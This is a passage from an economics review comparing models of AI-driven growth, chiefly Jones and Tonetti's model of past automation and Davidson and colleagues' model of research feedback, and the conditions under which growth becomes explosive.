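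In the case where task complexity has a maximum, Korinek and Suh spread tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity up to that limit. Exponential growth in computation then automates the same number of tasks every year, which is the steady schedule in the review. They simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5, following a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, and in both cases growth settles at the 18% ceiling. In a mixed scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves an unbounded tail, and most of the automation comes near the beginning. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around year nine, when capital has caught up and labour is scarce again.

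At the current pace of computing, ordinary growth requires an extremely thick tail. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a θ of 1% means that each tenfold increase automates only about 1% of the remaining tasks. Halving the remainder would take about 71 orders of magnitude, far more than any gap the detailed forecasts suggest. At ρ = −1, a tenfold increase would have to automate only 12% of the remaining tasks for labour's effectiveness to grow by 30% a year. The comparison is loose, because Korinek and Suh mean the computation used to perform tasks, while the forecasts concern training. Growth in computing will also slow when spending does, and θ would fall in proportion. Still, anyone who defends the objection and expects growth to stay near its present rate has to point to limits other than computation, such as data or the building of robots.

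One argument that automation would eventually cover every task is that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which is why Korinek and Suh consider bounded task complexity. They also note that societies may choose to keep some tasks for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that full automation would eventually arrive even without rapid progress in AI. If machines could do all work at some cost, however high, rising wages would eventually make them worth building. This argument does not imply a date, and wages growing at 2% a year take 116 years to rise tenfold. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive at a task as data on it accumulate. Full automation is then inevitable when tasks are complements, but the result guarantees it only in the limit.

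A finite end would not guarantee a burst of growth either. For a 100-fold gain to arrive evenly over a century at ρ = −1, machines would have to take over 2.5% of the original tasks in the first year and 0.26% in the last. For a 10,000-fold gain over 80 years, the pace would have to fall from 5.7% to 0.06%. Contrary to what Erdil and Besiroglu suggest, it is therefore easy to construct a scenario with full automation and no explosive growth, provided that automation slows about tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Harder remaining tasks would slow automation, but wages would give firms more reason to automate. As labour crowds into the last few tasks, they account for a growing share of all costs, so a firm saves more by automating one of them than it would have by automating any of the earlier ones.

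## Models that derive the pace of automation

The models discussed so far cannot show whether automation would slow down or speed up, because they take its schedule as an input. Newer models derive the schedule from a feedback loop in which research improves machines, firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a worker, and the extra output pays for more research. *GATE* (2025), which Epoch AI offers as an interactive simulation, is one attempt to link computing power, algorithms and automation to the wider economy.

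Two models give very different results. In the main scenario of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years.

### How past automation raised output

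Jones and Tonetti start from an economy of complementary tasks like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, but give machines and people separate productivities at each task, which can change over time. A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. Output rises later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

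This weakens the case for a late burst of growth. In the earlier example of steady automation, a task became many times more productive in the year that machines took it over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the improvement takes decades. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that starts out level with a worker takes about 64 years to become ten times as productive as the worker. AI may not follow this pattern, because an AI system could cost far less than a worker as soon as it is good enough for the job. Output would then jump when the system replaced the worker.

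Jones and Tonetti's estimate depends on how much work machines already do. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT. For each sector, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle perform, then estimated how automated each one was in successive decades. The average level of automation in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell by about 1.7% a year, much as in Aghion and colleagues' constant-fraction schedule. The rate was about 1.6% before 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7% after 2000, so the spread of computers did not produce a lasting acceleration.

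Jones and Tonetti combined these shares with data on output and incomes, and assumed that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. This assumption is plausible if, as Moravec's paradox suggests, tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional capital and labour do not explain. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of all past growth to automation.

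### Why cheap software adds so little

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the corrected average that Havranek and colleagues found for substitution between capital and labour. They treat such estimates as an upper limit on substitution between tasks, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. Spending on computers also supports a low value. Computing power has become far cheaper since 2000, but the share of US business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If other tasks were easy to replace with computing, that share should have risen.

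If AI supplied unlimited output on tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

At σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of output, and an unlimited supply of it would add about 19%. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, according to Conversable Economist, gives a gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs, which implies a σ of 0.2. Automating half the inputs would add 35% at a σ of 0.3 and double output at 0.5.

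These calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the workers already doing them, the 19% gain from unlimited cognitive labour at σ = 0.3 would become almost 80%. Many office workers could not quickly become electricians or nurses, so the 19% figure may be a better guide to the first few years and the 80% figure to later decades. Neither figure includes the effect of cheap cognitive labour on research.

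### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model research by adding a stock of ideas that makes people and machines more productive, but machines much more so. A fixed share of output pays for research, which adds to the stock. New ideas become harder to find, so a permanent 1% rise in research spending eventually raises the stock by only a third of 1%.

In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns and machines keep their advantage of 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant 2% growth.

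In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the advantage is at least 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The growth rates for earlier years suggest that it would cross the 30% threshold in the mid-2050s. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate, so its dates are not forecasts. The interval is more useful than the dates, with the explosion coming about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

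The strength of the feedback between output and research explains why the simulations diverge. Jones and Tonetti measure it with Φ, the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output, and with it research spending, rises by 1%. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{3}\left(a_L + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,a_K\right)$$

The factor of one third reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A 1% larger stock of ideas makes people a_L per cent more productive and machines a_K per cent more productive. Capital's long-run share of income is s_K, and the fraction s_K/(1 − s_K), about 0.57, accounts for machines doing only part of the work and for higher output paying for more machines. In both simulations, a_L is 0.5. If past patterns continue, a_K is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. If all machines improve like computers, a_K is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

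When Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is stronger than the last and growth keeps accelerating. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate,

$$\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. The economy approaches this rate so slowly that it hardly matters this century. The rate is also very sensitive to the estimates behind it. If machines improved 3.9 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6, with everything else unchanged, Φ would reach 1 and growth would have no ceiling.

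These results apply when people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes in both simulations. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Their examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused dementia patient at night.

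When AI continues past patterns, all three paths look the same for about 75 years. This is good support for the slow-automation objection, since even an economy certain to automate everything would show no explosive growth in that time. The simulation based on computers supports Erdil and Besiroglu's reply instead, because growth becomes explosive after several decades of being merely fast.

### How firm the numbers are

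Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary. Their estimate of the income gain in 2060 was 19% in the January 2026 version, 13% in the March version, and 15% in slides that Jones presented in May. All three describe a slow acceleration. Whether growth eventually explodes is less certain, because the January parameters implied a Φ above 1 and the March parameters implied one just below 1. The fast simulation has changed more, with growth in 2040 rising from just under 10% in March to 13% in May.

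In January, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. Their robustness checks in March show how sensitive the results are to it. If machines took over tasks at half the measured rate, the estimated minimum gap between machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimate also depends on σ and is 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 and 6.2 at σ = 0.5.

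The checks cover the history, not the simulations, but an approximation in the same paper gives an idea of what would happen to the forecasts:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \theta/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

Here θ is the yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, and 3% is the growth of total output. The measured θ of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1. Φ rises to 1.3 with σ at 0.5, so past patterns alone would eventually lead to an explosion, and falls to 0.8 with σ at 0.1. Halving θ instead gives a Φ of 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3% a year, which is slower than today. So if ChatGPT overstated past automation by a factor of two, the model could predict a slowdown.

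By the same relationship, at σ = 0.3, explosive growth of 30% a year in total output would require the share of tasks left to people to fall by about 17% a year, even if the economy could build machines fast enough. That is ten times the measured rate and about four times the rate in the computer industry. Over a decade, people's share would drop from 19% to about 3%, compared with 16% at the historical rate.

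### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Critics of the model accept much of its account of history but doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that nothing in an early version of the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, but Coey argues that firms would in practice direct research at whatever was holding production back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that speed up their own development.

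The omission of research directed at bottlenecks is serious, but it has a limited effect on the forecast. As Clancy pointed out to Besiroglu, firms have long had an incentive to do this research, and the measured pace of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts. A much faster pace would require AI to make the research more productive, beyond the investment that bottlenecks already attract. Coey suggests that AI may do this by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed.

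Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment instead of population. This would remove the main limit on growth for any task software can do. It would do less for physical tasks, unless the number of robots could also grow with investment.

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. The value of σ would then matter much less, because human labour would no longer limit output. The post also notes that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

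If robots arrive that soon, Jones and Tonetti's own model supports the conclusion, since growth explodes once no task needs people. The evidence for the date is weaker. The post relies heavily on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that the trend extends to physical work. It cites research on robot dexterity, but a robot that can handle objects well may still be far from able to repair an unfamiliar house. In his slides, Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning, because they are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. However, those cars required a long effort on a single task, while general-purpose robots might spread their development costs over many.

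### When research speeds up research

Davidson and colleagues build their model around the feedback that Coey found missing. They divide innovation into sectors. In the technological feedback loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips give software researchers more computing power. In the economic feedback loop, innovation raises output, which pays for more research.

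Both loops counteract diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. Suppose every 1% improvement in software made the next one 1.5% harder. If AI did the research and became only 1% more productive with each improvement, progress would slow. If better chips and larger budgets added another 0.7%, research capacity would grow faster than the difficulty and progress would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind, in which growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops exceeds the diminishing returns.

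They define growth as "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, so even a slow rise from 2% to 3% would qualify for as long as it continued. Growth rises much faster in their simulation, which they calibrate to recent trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. No real economy can produce infinite output, but growth would have to pass 30% before reaching that point.

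In Jones and Tonetti's example of free software, software is a product, and an unlimited amount of it is worth little because other tasks hold back production. Davidson and colleagues instead treat software research as a source of progress in every other sector. Its effect can therefore greatly exceed its share of output, provided that the other sectors can use its discoveries.

Bottlenecks could prevent this. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited machine output on 5% of tasks would raise total output by only about 8%, even if the displaced workers moved to the other tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year gives only steady growth. Under strong complementarity, explosive growth would therefore require machines to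 take over a larger fraction each year, or to finish the last tasks by a definite date. Full automation of software research meets that requirement, but only in one sector.

Davidson and colleagues point out that AI companies increasingly use AI to accelerate their own research. That alone does not show that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which their condition requires. AI would also have to take over the tasks that Jones regards as the human bottleneck in research, such as choosing which hypothesis to test. Even if AI research progressed rapidly, discoveries might be slow to reach factories, hospitals and building sites.

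The two models are therefore less contradictory than their headline results suggest. Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over work across a whole economy, including physical tasks, and ask what happens if that process continues or speeds up. Davidson and colleagues start after AI has taken over an entire field of research. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about where AI's progress comes from and how easily it spreads.

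| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | A single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks | Research in each sector makes research in others more productive |
| Basis for the parameters | US private business since 1950, or the computer industry since 1987 | Recent trends in AI progress |
| Initial automation | Machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, or about 4% in the fast simulation | AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors |
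| Bottlenecks | Strong complementarity between tasks, with σ at 0.3 | Fast enough automation of tasks overcomes them |
| Result | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or an explosion after about 40 years | A singularity within six years |
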